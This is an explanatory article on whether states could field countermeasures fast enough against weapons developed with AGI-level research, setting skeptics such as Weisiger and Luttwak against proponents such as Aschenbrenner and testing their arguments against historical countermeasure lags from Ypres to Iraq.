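# Military countermeasures and AGI-accelerated weapons research: can rivals still adapt in time?

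## The dispute and the two speeds it turns on

A military countermeasure is any device, deployment or practice that reduces the effect of an enemy weapon or sensor. Examples include gas masks, decoys, radio jamming and moving trucks only at night. Armies have often found some answer to each other's new weapons, though sometimes late and after heavy losses. Writers on artificial intelligence and war disagree about whether armies could still do this if one side's weapons came from AI systems that did research as well as human scientists, or much better.

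Poison gas in the First World War is a well-documented exchange of this kind. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops released 160 tons of chlorine into a light wind blowing toward the Allied trenches. The French defenses collapsed, leaving a gap 6.5 kilometers wide. According to Veterans Affairs Canada's *2nd Battle of Ypres*, the Germans had planned only a limited offensive, had too few reserves to exploit the gap, and distrusted their own gas. They advanced 3.25 kilometers and dug in.

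Countermeasures came quickly, though the first were crude. When the Germans attacked with gas again two days later, Canadian troops held cloth soaked in water or urine over their faces. On 3 May the British army issued 30,000 cotton pads soaked in sodium bicarbonate. By 6 June, at most 45 days after the first attack, British and Canadian troops in France had the hypo helmet, a chemically treated flannel hood with a small window. Cluny Macpherson, a Newfoundland army doctor, had developed it from a captured German helmet (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Hypo Helmet*).

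Germany then changed the gas. When it first used phosgene against the British, in December 1915, the troops already had a newer helmet, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. Mustard gas, introduced in July 1917, was harder to deal with because it burned any exposed skin, and a mask covers only the face. Gas kept injuring soldiers until the end of the war, but the original hope that it would break the enemy's defenses, get the armies moving again and so help win the war "was definitely not fulfilled," according to the survey *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*.

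Skeptics of a decisive AI advantage expect AI-designed weapons to follow the same pattern as earlier ones. A new weapon does harm, the enemy looks for cheap ways to blunt it, and the advantage shrinks before it can settle a war between well-armed states. Weisiger (2025) writes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that "every innovation spurs counter-innovations to limit its effects." Proponents reply that countermeasures worked because both sides innovated at roughly the same pace. A state with far better AI could introduce new weapons, and answers to the countermeasures, before its rival had dealt with the first ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, expects a century of military progress to fit into less than a decade.

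### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, including research. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it. The two camps in this dispute often picture different machines. Weisiger considers an AGI that makes better and faster decisions than human commanders, and mostly asks what it could do on a battlefield. Aschenbrenner has in mind billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the smartest human. A reader could consistently believe that a rival would cope with Weisiger's AGI but be helpless against Aschenbrenner's superintelligence.

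Both arguments involve a leader, the state with the better AI, and a follower, the rival that must adapt to whatever the leader builds. The length of the leader's lead is uncertain and matters a good deal. Aschenbrenner mostly discusses leads of one to three years, but thinks a few months could be enough if AI improves very fast.

Proponents claim the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a military lead so large that rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, cannot effectively resist. That is a much higher bar than winning a battle or even a war. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, complained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the term "decisive strategic advantage" lumps together several things, including having the means to dominate a rival and being willing to use them. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United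 States had nuclear weapons for some years before the Soviet Union but did not act on the advantage. American leaders thought the public would not stand for an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war.

A counter-countermeasure is a change to a weapon or sensor that restores its effect after a countermeasure. Mustard gas was at least partly one, because soldiers had learned to protect their lungs and it attacked the skin as well.

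Fielding means producing a system, delivering it to units and training them to use it. A laboratory can have a countermeasure well before an army does, and an army can hand out equipment that doesn't work. In late April 1915 Britain sent its troops in Flanders more than a million respirators that volunteers had made from cotton-wool and stockinette. They did not keep out the gas when it reached the trenches in a dense cloud, according to a report from that year in Scientific American's *Defense against Poison Gas, 1915*. The useful measure is therefore the countermeasure lag, the time from a weapon's first effective use, or from its discovery by the rival, to a fielded countermeasure that works. At Ypres the lag would be a week or two if counted to the first respirators, but it was about six weeks if counted to the hood that followed. Even that is generous, since the hood fogged up, gave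 men headaches and made it hard to aim a rifle.

### Action and reaction, in peace and in war

Strategists often call this back-and-forth "action-reaction." The phrase dates back at least to a speech Robert McNamara, then US secretary of defense, gave to editors and publishers in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race," he told them. In *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), Michael Krepon calls the passage containing this line the best definition of the idea.

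In an awkward speech, McNamara announced a missile defense but devoted nearly three-fourths of the text to the nuclear balance with the Soviet Union, in which each country could destroy the other, and argued that a missile defense would not change that balance. The United States would build a "thin" system for about $5 billion, aimed at the small force of missiles that China might have by the mid-1970s. A "heavy" system against Soviet missiles would cost about $40 billion and would not significantly improve security. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967) reported his reasoning the next day. An enemy could defeat any such system by sending more warheads, or more dummy warheads, than the defender had interceptors, and the Soviets would have every motive to do so.

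McNamara had reason to think so, because the United States was doing much the same thing. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* put American spending on penetration aids, devices that help a missile get past defenses, at about $1.2 billion over five or six years. He argued that these aids already gave the United States the technology to counter any change the Soviet Union was likely to make to its defenses in the foreseeable future.

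Unlike Ypres, this example comes from peacetime, when a state reacts to what it believes its rival is building or might build. In his speech, McNamara included "realistically potential actions" among the triggers for a response. People were already arguing about how the Soviets would cancel out the American system before either of its two interceptor missiles had attempted an interception. Such reactions can come early enough that a new weapon never gives its owner an advantage, but they can also be slow or misdirected. Wohlstetter (1974), a leading critic of the action-reaction idea, stressed that decisions about developing and deploying weapons take many years to come into effect. A government that starts a program now therefore has to rely on a forecast of what its rival will have when the program is finished.

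Defenders have better information when they adapt during a war. The weapon is in use, its victims can describe it, and defenders sometimes capture enemy equipment, such as the helmet Macpherson worked from. People also try harder when they are under attack. But the defender is already taking losses, has to use the factories and materials available, and may lose the war before finding an answer.

How quickly an army finds fixes under attack is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a government can prepare in peacetime for a weapon it has never seen, and vice versa. Which kind of reaction matters for AGI depends largely on how much the follower can see. Winter-Levy observed that if a state filled the oceans with underwater sensors or built a vast missile defense, rivals could notice the physical changes and would have time to respond. If the same state used better AI to analyze intelligence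 it was already collecting, its rivals might not notice.

### Two speeds

The 80,000 Hours interview, published in March 2026, also contains the clearest statement of what the two camps disagree about. The subject was whether AI could let one country destroy another's nuclear forces, but the point applies to weapons in general. Winter-Levy said the critical question is how fast AI progresses and produces an advantage, in calendar months or years, compared with how fast the threatened states adapt. If the advantage builds faster than they adapt, "windows of vulnerability" open.

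The first speed covers more than the progress of AI. Even a superb weapon design gives the leader no immediate advantage. Someone still has to build the weapon, test it, work out how to fight with it and persuade a cautious government to rely on it, and Winter-Levy expects all of that to take much longer than the breakthrough itself. The follower's speed also depends on more than engineering. A state can fall behind because its rival is very fast or because its own ministries are slow, and the window looks the same in either case.

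### When a window is long enough

The window of advantage is the period in which a weapon works and no adequate countermeasure is in the field. If the follower learns of the weapon only when it first suffers an effective attack, the window is as long as the countermeasure lag. If the follower learns of it earlier, the window shrinks by the warning time, and enough warning eliminates it.

A window alone does not make a weapon decisive. Two further things have to be true:

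1. The window must last longer than the time the leader needs to exploit it, meaning the time to turn the weapon's effect into a result that the follower cannot reverse.
2. The weapon's effect within that time must be large enough to produce such a result.

The gas attack at Ypres worked for some hours as well as its inventors could have wanted, but the German army had no force ready to exploit it. The attack also prompted the Allies to begin their response, so the Germans gave up surprise for a few kilometers of Belgium. A leader with a single new weapon faces the same problem. Striking early reveals the weapon before the leader has enough of them, while waiting to build up a stock gives the follower more time to find out.

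During the Cold War, the United States had a long-lasting advantage in tracking submarines, but it was too small to be decisive. Winter-Levy described a period, perhaps from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge, partly because the Soviets were slow to make their boats quieter. Two decades is a very long time for such an advantage to last, but the Navy never tracked the submarines well enough for a first strike that would leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. Tracking most of them would not have been nearly enough, because the rest could still have fired back.

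As an example with invented numbers, suppose the leader fields a drone that blinds the follower's air-defense radars. While the radars are blind, the leader can bomb airfields and destroy 10 percent of the follower's original fleet of combat aircraft each week. The follower permanently loses control of its own skies once 60 percent are gone, so the leader needs six weeks. The follower, taken by surprise, needs two weeks to work out what is wrong with its radars, four to design a fix, and ten to build the fix, install it and train the crews. Its countermeasure lag, and so the window, is 16 weeks. The drone decides the air war because the leader can do sufficient damage before the window closes.

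If the only change were that a spy had described the drone to the follower 12 weeks before the first attack, the window would shrink to four weeks, and the leader would destroy 40 percent of the aircraft before the radars came back. If the only change were that half the aircraft sat in mountain shelters that no bomb could reach, the leader could destroy no more than 50 percent, however long the window lasted. Excellent AI of its own would help the follower less than one might expect, because even if it eliminated the four weeks of design work, the lag would still be 12 weeks, twice as long as the leader needs.

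The proponents' reply concerns what happens after the first fix. Suppose the leader keeps modifying the drone and the follower takes 16 weeks to answer each new version. If the leader fields a new version every 20 weeks, the follower's radars work for the last four weeks of each cycle. If it fields one every 12 weeks, they never work, because the next version always arrives before the follower has answered the last one. But the leader has to build and deliver each version and train its crews before it can use that version, so faster design allows a new version every 12 weeks only if the leader's factories and training schools can keep up.

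## Why skeptics expect a cheap countermeasure to every weapon

Skeptics seldom write their argument out step by step. It seems to need five premises:

1. Using a weapon successfully reveals it to the enemy.
2. The enemy then makes countering it a top priority.
3. Some countermeasure exists.
4. The countermeasure costs less than the weapon.
5. The countermeasure reaches the field before the weapon has decided the war.

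It is close to generally true that every weapon has some countermeasure, but not that the countermeasure will be cheap or effective. A modern weapon is part of a network that includes sensors that find targets, commanders who choose among them, weapons that hit them, and communications that link all of these. Stillion and Clark call this a battle network in *What it Takes to Win*. An enemy who interferes with any part of it will reduce the weapon's effect at least a little, but the reduction may be too small to matter.

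The other premises are tendencies. Soldiers notice when a weapon is killing them, but they may not know how it found them. Weisiger expects that when a technology gives one side a significant advantage, it will become the other side's obvious target. That is reasonable, but armies sometimes misjudge what is hurting them, or know and fail to act. The price and timing of countermeasures vary from war to war, and skeptics and proponents disagree mainly about the timing.

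Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues in *Innovation and Adaptation in War* that militaries copy and counter new technology so quickly that the benefits of having it first soon disappear, according to a summary in The Signal (2025). The historian Richard Overy also says "catch-up" has been central to military affairs for millennia. But he wrote this in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* (2024), a review of a book by Andrew Krepinevich subtitled "How Disruptive Military Innovation Determines the Fates of Great Powers." Both views can be right if rivals nearly always catch up but some do so only after losing a decisive war.

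### Five kinds of countermeasure

Jamming works because many weapons need a signal. A radar has to detect its own echo, and a drone's operator has to send it commands. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequency so that the receiver cannot pick out the signal. An aircraft has an advantage when it jams the radar looking for it, because the radar's pulse has to travel out and back while the jammer's noise travels only one way. The echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance and the noise with the square, so doubling the distance makes the echo 16 times weaker but the noise only four times weaker. A small jammer can hide an aircraft from a much more powerful radar at long range, though the echo will stand out again once the aircraft comes close enough.

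Radar designers respond to jamming with counter-countermeasures such as frequency hopping, in which the transmitter keeps switching channels. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues note in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that such techniques work only if they are more advanced than the enemy's jamming, which commits both sides to an endless technological race.

Decoys work by making it hard for an attacker to tell real targets from false ones. Suppose a missile destroys whatever it strikes, and the defender parks nine copies beside one real launcher. If the attacker's sensors cannot distinguish them, a single shot has a 10 percent chance of destroying the launcher, compared with 100 percent without the copies. Firing three missiles at three different objects raises the chance to 30 percent, and the attacker needs ten missiles to be certain of destroying the launcher.

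The calculation holds only if the copies are indistinguishable from the real target. If a new heat sensor lets the attacker rule out six of the copies, four objects remain and the chance per shot rises to 25 percent. A decoy therefore has to match whatever the enemy's sensor measures. One meant to fool a radar needs the right echo, but it doesn't have to look like an aircraft to a person. McNamara's dummy warheads relied on the same principle.

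Dispersal reduces the number of targets each strike can hit. If 40 aircraft stand on one airfield, a single large strike might destroy them all. If they are spread over 20 airstrips, the same strike would destroy two, and the attacker would have to find and hit 20 places to destroy all 40.

Hardening targets makes the attacker use more force against each one. For an ordinary explosion in the open, the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the charge. If a concrete shelter halves the distance at which a bomb can destroy an aircraft, the attacker needs eight times as much explosive to restore it. The attacker can also respond by aiming more accurately. In a talk on his book *Strategy*, the military strategist Edward Luttwak (2002) said that the Gulf War had made precision routine and fairly inexpensive, so the difficulty shifted from hitting a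 target to knowing what to hit. A bomb would miss its aim point by three feet, but American intelligence might report only that there were biological weapons at Salman Pak, an Iraqi site he described as being as big as all the boroughs of New York. Against such precise weapons, a defender may gain more by hiding targets than by hardening them.

Finally, the target can behave differently. Soldiers can move at night, stay off the radio or avoid staying long in one place. In early 2020, during the fighting around Idlib in northern Syria, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones. According to Calcara and colleagues, Turkey abruptly lost this advantage when the Syrian army and its allies stopped using cell phones and sent messages on paper.

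Many of these countermeasures need little or no research. Weisiger mentions that both sides in Ukraine use netting against drones, alongside more advanced jammers. A follower years behind in AI can still hang nets, dig shelters and write on paper, and the leader can't directly stop this with better laboratories. But the follower has to work out which habit is getting its soldiers killed and persuade tired people to give it up.

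### What a countermeasure costs and how well it has to work

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to offset one dollar of the other side's spending. Suppose, in the example of the launcher and its nine copies, that each missile costs the attacker $1 million and each copy costs the defender $50,000, or $450,000 for all nine. To be sure of destroying the launcher, the attacker must fire ten missiles instead of one, at an extra cost of $9 million. The defender has therefore spent 5 cents to offset each dollar of the attacker's extra spending.

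If the attacker can do the same job with $20,000 drones, the nine extra shots cost only $180,000. The defender then spends $2.50 for every dollar it makes the attacker spend, and would do better to put the money into something else. So whether a countermeasure is cheap also depends on the price of the weapon.

Skeptics expect countermeasures to be cheap in general because a weapon has to find its target, reach it and do enough damage, while a countermeasure only has to spoil one of these steps. *The Paradoxes of War*, Reason's review of Luttwak's book, describes a recurring search for cheap, narrowly specialized means of defeating expensive, general-purpose forces. According to FPRI's *War and Technology* (2007), the number of the most powerful weapon systems has fallen since 1945, partly because military technology keeps getting more expensive. An army with few, expensive missiles is hurt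 most by wasting them on decoys.

Cheap drones reverse these roles, since the new weapon costs far less than the tank or ship it destroys. A Hoover Institution essay calls the current cost ratio "wildly in favor of the attacker" but predicts that the drones' advantage will shrink, probably very quickly, as countermeasures spread.

A countermeasure that only partly works can still be enough if it is adopted quickly. In the invented example from the previous section, the leader destroyed 10 percent of the follower's original air fleet each week, needed to destroy 60 percent, and had 16 weeks before the follower repaired its defenses. Suppose the follower cannot repair its radars any sooner but scatters its aircraft, which cuts the losses to 3 percent a week. If it does so on the first day, it loses 48 percent before the radars are repaired and keeps control of its skies. If it waits a week,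 it loses 55 percent. If it waits two weeks, it loses 62 percent and the air war.

### Weisiger on AGI

Weisiger applies this kind of reasoning to AGI. He first observes that opponents learn to be unpredictable. Game theorists call this playing a mixed strategy, which means choosing among options at random with fixed odds. Suppose an attacker can advance along either of two roads, and the defender has enough troops to block only one. If the defender tosses a coin to decide which road to block, the attacker will find its chosen road open half the time. Superhuman intelligence does not improve those odds, because there is no pattern to discover.

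Choosing at random which road to block protects a defender from a cleverer attacker, but an attacker with better sensors might still get through. If it could see which road the defender had blocked, and switch roads before the defender could react, it would get through every time.

Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which relied on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had recognized the deception sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have encircled the attackers. Weisiger argues that an AGI might have identified the best available gamble, but the plan could still have failed. He also thinks that a defender who disperses into cover and gives up territory to gain time would make any breakthrough require heavy losses. An AGI that could simulate the whole battle might find the way through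 with the fewest losses, but even that would be "far from free."

Weisiger takes AGI's speed more seriously than its intelligence. He grants that an AGI might direct drone swarms that overwhelm local defenses, or surveillance that leaves nowhere on the battlefield to hide. But he argues that firepower between well-armed states is so heavy that no system would survive long, so an army using AGI would need constant replacements and could fight only as fast as they arrived. He expects AGI to help most against militaries unprepared for modern war, and less against an advanced military without AGI. In the longer term, he thinks well-supplied defenders who use advanced AI would become even harder to dislodge.

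The point about replacements does not depend on the AGI making mistakes, so it would still hold if AI improved, unless the AI also helped the leader build factories. In November 2025, Weisiger also expected a military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could exploit, because the AI of the time combined impressive problem-solving with basic failures of reasoning. That argument is likely to weaken as AI improves.

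### Hiders and finders in three drone wars

Calcara and colleagues tested the skeptics' view more systematically on drones, which many people had called revolutionary. They argue that air warfare has been so lethal since the 1960s that an enemy can hit anything it can see. Aircraft and air defenses therefore compete to stay hidden while finding each other, and the winner is usually the side with better-trained people and a better combination of radars, jammers, missiles and tactics. If that is right, drones alone should not favor attackers, strengthen the weaker side or end close combat. The researchers checked these three predictions against wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh.

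In Libya in 2019 and 2020, the government in Tripoli fought the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. Haftar's Russian-made air defenses, supplied by the United Arab Emirates, soon halted Tripoli's drone operations, and by mid-2020 the government had lost 22 of its 24 drones. The balance changed in November 2019, when Turkey sent Tripoli surface-to-air missiles, which shot down Haftar's drones, and an electronic warfare system, which jammed his air defenses and let Tripoli's drones fly again. In May 2020 Haftar's crews got around the jamming by switching off their radars and using electro-optical sensors, which work from light or heat and emit nothing for an enemy to detect. They shot down several drones, but too late to affect the campaign.

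In Syria, Russian forces disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020. When rebels sent drones against two Russian bases in January 2018, the defenders shot down seven and took control of the rest electronically. Syrian crews using Russian equipment did much worse at Idlib, where they hid it poorly and had little experience with it. Around the same time, though, Syrian forces shot down ten Turkish drones within a few days.

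Nagorno-Karabakh is a difficult case for skeptics. Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian-held region on 27 September 2020 and won in 44 days. It sent old An-2 propeller planes, converted to fly by remote control, ahead as bait. When Armenian crews turned on their radars to track the planes, they revealed their positions, and Azerbaijan struck them with missiles and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. Early in the war, Azerbaijan's drones destroyed around 60 air defense systems, most of them old Soviet models. Armenian troops kept moving in large groups in daylight for days after the danger was obvious. Russian jammers and more modern missiles eventually made the drones less effective, but Armenia had too few of them and used them too late.

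Calcara and colleagues conclude that all three cases support their theory. The stronger side used drones more effectively, and close combat continued. In the battle for the city of Shusha, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines, then fought in the streets without effective drone support because of fog.

Their explanation of Armenia's defeat is convincing, but it also shows how the skeptics' argument can fail, because a weapon can defeat a follower even when someone else already sells the countermeasure. The systems that eventually worked against the drones were Russian designs that needed no new research. Armenia lost because it had not bought enough of them, deployed them or trained its soldiers for this kind of war.

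The authors acknowledge that their evidence, much of it from news reports and open sources, is not definitive. They studied only drones of the generation then in service that weighed more than 600 kilograms at takeoff. They see little reason to expect future wars to differ unless new technology significantly alters or ends the competition between hiding and finding. Proponents of decisive AI advantage think AGI could do that.

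A companion article, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), criticizes forecasters who imagine better drones but leave air defenses as they are, even though the same advances in sensors, data and machine learning will help the defender too. This warning is useful for predicting what AGI-designed weapons will do, but it assumes that both sides share in the progress. If only the leader has the better AI, its weapons could improve much faster than the follower's defenses.

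### Luttwak's paradox

Luttwak argues that success in war provokes the reaction that ends it. A company can keep selling more of a good product, but a state that keeps repeating a winning formula reaches what he calls a "culminating point of success" and then collapses. Its victories alarm neutral countries, which turn against it, and its defeated enemies find new allies. A state whose AI weapons worked too well might likewise face a coalition as well as a countermeasure.

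He illustrated the technical side in an interview recorded in 2024, ChinaTalk's *Ed Luttwak on Military Revolutions*. In 1943, after British and American bombers had burned Hamburg, the Royal Air Force told Winston Churchill that bombing alone could win the war. In Luttwak's telling, Churchill refused to rely on it because its success would make Germany shift resources into anti-aircraft guns and radar. Bomber losses then grew, and Germany dispersed the bombers' targets.

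Luttwak's other example is a country with three types of anti-aircraft missile, one of them far better than the rest. The enemy concentrates its countermeasures on the best one, so the lesser missiles may still be shooting down aircraft after the best has stopped working. In a passage quoted in Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy*, his book concludes that a prudent military needs "diverse second-best equipment" alongside the best. The leader could follow this advice too. AGI might make it much cheaper to design ten different weapons instead of one, but the leader would still have to build all ten.

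Luttwak imagines an antitank weapon that no countermeasure can defeat and predicts that the effect would be "no more tanks." The enemy would stop using tanks, and the weapon would run out of targets. This is an extreme change of behavior, and it would leave the enemy worse off than before, because its army would have to do without whatever the tanks did for it.

Luttwak's theory is also compatible with the proponents' view. In another passage that Warbird Forum quotes, he writes that a big enough outside change can stop a successful course of action from turning into its opposite. AGI might be such a change. In his 2002 talk, he described surprise as the condition in which the enemy is not reacting, which suspends the usual back-and-forth of war. A leader that kept fielding new weapons before the follower had responded to the last ones would have something like permanent surprise.

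### Expensive countermeasures and their side effects

Some weapons have gone decades without a cheap countermeasure. In the ChinaTalk interview, Luttwak himself said that technology sometimes "changes everything," citing the machine gun. Hiram Maxim invented his automatic gun in the 1880s, and the tanks that could advance against such guns first saw battle in 1916. Trenches protected soldiers cheaply in the meantime but could not help them cross open ground, which suggests that an army may find a cheap way to survive a weapon long before it finds a way to win against it.

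Long-range nuclear missiles have gone without a cheap countermeasure for more than 60 years. They are an exception to the skeptics' premise, but they support the skeptics' conclusion because the follower may own such missiles too. Weisiger relies on this when he argues that nuclear weapons are easier to hide and launch than to find and stop.

Other countermeasures worked but were very expensive. Surface-to-air missiles made high-altitude flight too dangerous even for the most advanced American aircraft, and forced the United States to cancel the XB-70 bomber. According to Calcara and colleagues, the Soviet Union spent $30 billion on the launchers in the 1950s and 1960s, 15 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union could afford that, but a smaller or poorer follower might know exactly what it needed and be unable to pay for it.

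Countermeasures also have drawbacks beyond their price. Air defense crews who switch off their radar are harder to find, but they also see less. Paper messages can't be tracked the way phones can, but they move only as fast as the person carrying them. During the Vietnam War, the threat of Soviet-made missiles forced American aircraft to fly lower, where anti-aircraft guns could reach them. Air forces call this virtual attrition, meaning that a weapon makes the enemy less effective by changing its behavior, even when the weapon destroys nothing.

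A follower's countermeasures may also conflict when it faces several new weapons at once. Accurate bombing pushes it to scatter its units, but scattered units need radios to coordinate, and radio transmissions help the enemy find them. An army that scatters and rarely uses its radios may survive for a long time, but it will struggle to gather enough force in one place to counterattack.

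## How long countermeasures took in earlier wars

The skeptics' fifth premise is that a countermeasure reaches the field before the weapon has decided the war. Of their premises, this is the easiest to check against past conflicts. In the cases below, countermeasures took from a few weeks to about twenty years, and a superpower was the slowest to adapt. The dates are less exact than they look, because a crude fix often came long before a good one.

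| Weapon or sensor | First effective use | Countermeasure | Lag | Main cause of delay | Effect of the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German X-Gerät bombing beams | August 1940 | Corrected jammers, November 1940 | About 14 weeks | Finding out how the beams worked | Severe damage to Coventry |
| British radar-blinding foil | July 1943 | New fighter tactics, August 1943; new radar, from late 1943 | 3–4 weeks; then 3–8 months | Tactics first, then production | Hamburg burned, but Germany fought on |
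| German acoustic torpedo | September 1943 | Towed noisemakers, autumn 1943 | A few weeks | Production | None |
| Arab air defenses | October 1973 | Drones, jamming and missiles, by 1981–82 | 7–9 years | Development and training | Helped Egypt gain a foothold in Sinai |
| US tracking of Soviet submarines | 1960s | Longer-range missiles, 1973; quieter submarines, 1978 to mid-1980s | Up to 20 years or more | Engineering, priorities and American secrecy | No war tested it |
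| Radio-controlled roadside bombs in Iraq | 2003 | Jammers on most patrols, 2006–07 | About 3 years | Production and procurement | Heavy American losses |

### Bombing beams and radar foil

In 1940 German bombers found English targets at night by radio. A transmitter sent out two slightly overlapping beams, one carrying dots and the other dashes. The two signals merged into a steady tone along the center line, and another beam crossed that line to show the crew where to drop the bombs. British intelligence worked this out from prisoners' conversations, decrypted messages and the wreck of a bomber whose landing receiver was far more sensitive than landing required. In June a British aircrew using an amateur radio set bought in a London shop found the beams, which crossed over the Rolls-Royce engine factory at Derby.

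The British easily disrupted this first system, Knickebein, by broadcasting extra dots, at first with converted medical equipment. They had jammers working by about the time the heavy night raids began in September.

X-Gerät was much more accurate and harder to jam. A specialist bomber group first used it over Britain in mid-August, and later marked targets with flares for the other crews. The physicist R. V. Jones had correctly guessed how the beams were laid out, but the British had measured their audio tone as 1,500 hertz instead of 2,000, so a sharp filter in the German receiver shut out the jamming. On 14 November the bombers wrecked the center of Coventry and killed more than 500 people.

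On 6 November 1940, a bomber with an X-Gerät set crashed on the Dorset coast, and examining the set showed the British what was wrong with their jammers. They had corrected the jammers by 19 November, 13 days later, when the jamming interfered with a raid on Birmingham, although the bombers still did great damage. Nearly all of the 14-week lag went into understanding the system.

A third system, Y-Gerät, was effective only briefly, if at all. A German physicist had leaked a description of it in 1939, and by chance it worked on the same frequency as the BBC's idle television transmitter. The British used the transmitter to send back false distance readings, at low power at first, so that German aircrews and ground controllers blamed each other. Germany then gave up on radio navigation over Britain. The British had become quicker at countering these systems partly because all three were variations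 on one idea. A follower would lose that advantage if a leader kept inventing weapons that worked on different principles.

Three years later the British surprised the Germans in turn, with strips of aluminum foil. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects the signal strongly, so a cloud of strips can hide a fleet of bombers. British scientists had shown this by early 1942 and code-named the foil Window. The air force held it back for more than a year because the Germans could copy it immediately and use it to hide their own bombers over Britain. German scientists had made the same discovery, and their superiors had suppressed it for the same reason.

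On the night of 24 July 1943, bombers dropped the foil on the way to Hamburg, and 12 of 791 failed to return. The loss rate was 1.5 percent, down from nearly 5 percent in the preceding months' raids on the Ruhr. The attacks on Hamburg over the following nights killed roughly 37,000 people. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, warned Hitler that similar attacks on six more cities would halt arms production.

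Speer was probably too pessimistic, and the British could not burn six more cities before the defenses recovered. German controllers stopped trying to steer each fighter to a single bomber. Instead, they sent fighters to hunt by the light of the fires, or broadcast the position of the whole bomber stream. These tactics needed little new equipment. On 17 August, three and a half weeks after the first use of foil, the British lost 40 of the 596 bombers they sent to Peenemünde. A new airborne radar, with a wavelength too long for the existing foil strips to affect, began reaching German squadrons in late 1943 and was common by early 1944. In March 1944, the British lost 95 of 795 bombers in a single raid on Nuremberg. They did not get a close look at the radar until July, when a German crew landed in England by mistake. About ten days later, the British were dropping longer strips.

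### Quick and slow answers to submarines

In September 1943 German submarines attacked two Atlantic convoys with a torpedo that steered toward the sound of a ship's propellers. In a few days they sank three escorts and crippled a fourth. Within weeks, Allied escorts were towing noisemakers that attracted the torpedo because they were louder than the ship. Some were little more than metal bars that clattered together. The noise also made it harder for the escorts to hear submarines on their own sonar.

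The Allies needed little research for the countermeasure because they had intelligence about the torpedo and already had one of their own, which had sunk its first submarine that May. The Germans were slow to notice the countermeasure because their submarines dived deep after firing and the crews often mistook a distant explosion for a hit. In any case, the torpedo came too late. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000), a history of anti-submarine warfare, dates the turning point in the Atlantic to the spring and summer of 1943, when long-range aircraft with radar protected the convoys.

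Those aircraft were themselves a slow response to an earlier problem. Between the wars the Royal Navy had developed sonar to find submerged submarines, while the German navy practiced attacking at night on the surface, where sonar was useless. From June to October 1940 Britain lost 1.4 million tons of merchant shipping, 30 percent of it in convoy. The Allies took almost three years to bring the submarines under control. They had to develop the radar, but Cote gives at least as much weight to political leaders' willingness to make the Atlantic a priority.

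In 1917 most of the delay came from doctrine. German submarines began sinking merchant ships without warning in February, and over the next year the Allies lost more than 5.5 million tons of shipping. Sailing merchant ships together under escort worked, but the Royal Navy had at first resisted it. Convoys required no new inventions, though they needed many escorts, some of which the American navy supplied.

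### Arab missiles and Israeli drones

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Soviet-made missiles and guns protected their armies from air attack. One mobile missile, the SA-6, used guidance signals that Israel's jammers and warning receivers could not handle. Israel lost around 100 aircraft in less than three weeks, roughly a quarter of its combat aircraft. Israel had some warning, since Egyptian missiles had shot down several of its best aircraft in 1970.

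The Israeli army provided the first effective countermeasure to Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles. Israeli troops crossed the Suez Canal on the night of 15 October and overran missile sites on the far bank, which opened a gap for Israeli aircraft. Egypt's own plan also limited how long the missiles could protect its forces. When Egyptian tanks advanced beyond the missiles' range on 14 October, Israel destroyed more than 200 of them.

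The Israeli air force used its own countermeasure on 9 June 1982 in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Israel sent drones that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired, which gave away their positions. Israel then jammed the radars and struck them with missiles and bombs. It destroyed 17 of 19 missile batteries in about two hours without losing an aircraft to them. Azerbaijan used a cheaper version of this tactic in 2020, with old propeller planes as bait.

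Counting to 1982 overstates how long Israel took to counter Syria's missiles, at almost nine years, because Israel's government had already ordered a strike on them in April 1981 and called it off because of clouds. Israel had to develop the drones, connect them to its jammers and strike aircraft, and rehearse the attack. Without a war to test the result, nobody outside Israel could tell when it was ready, apparently including Syria, which left its batteries in place.

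A temporary weapons advantage can be enough for a leader with limited aims, even if it is too short for conquest. Egypt's missiles gave it such an advantage in the 1973 war. Israel won on the battlefield, but Egypt had wanted only a foothold across the Suez Canal and a reason for the great powers to reopen negotiations. It got both, and later recovered all of Sinai by treaty.

### Jammers in Iraq

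Insurgents in Iraq began planting roadside bombs in large numbers in the summer of 2003. They set off many of the bombs by radio, using parts from car alarms, cordless phones and garage-door openers. A jammer on a passing vehicle can drown out the trigger signal. The US Army already had a 1990s device that made incoming artillery shells explode too early, and an adapted version reached Iraq within months.

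There were very few jammers, and most patrols did not have adequate ones until 2006 or 2007. Some jammers interfered with each other or with the soldiers' own radios. Meanwhile, bomb makers switched to wires, pressure plates and the infrared sensors used in burglar alarms. American troops began pushing a heated metal box on a pole in front of their vehicles to set off the infrared bombs early. The insurgents responded by aiming the charge farther back.

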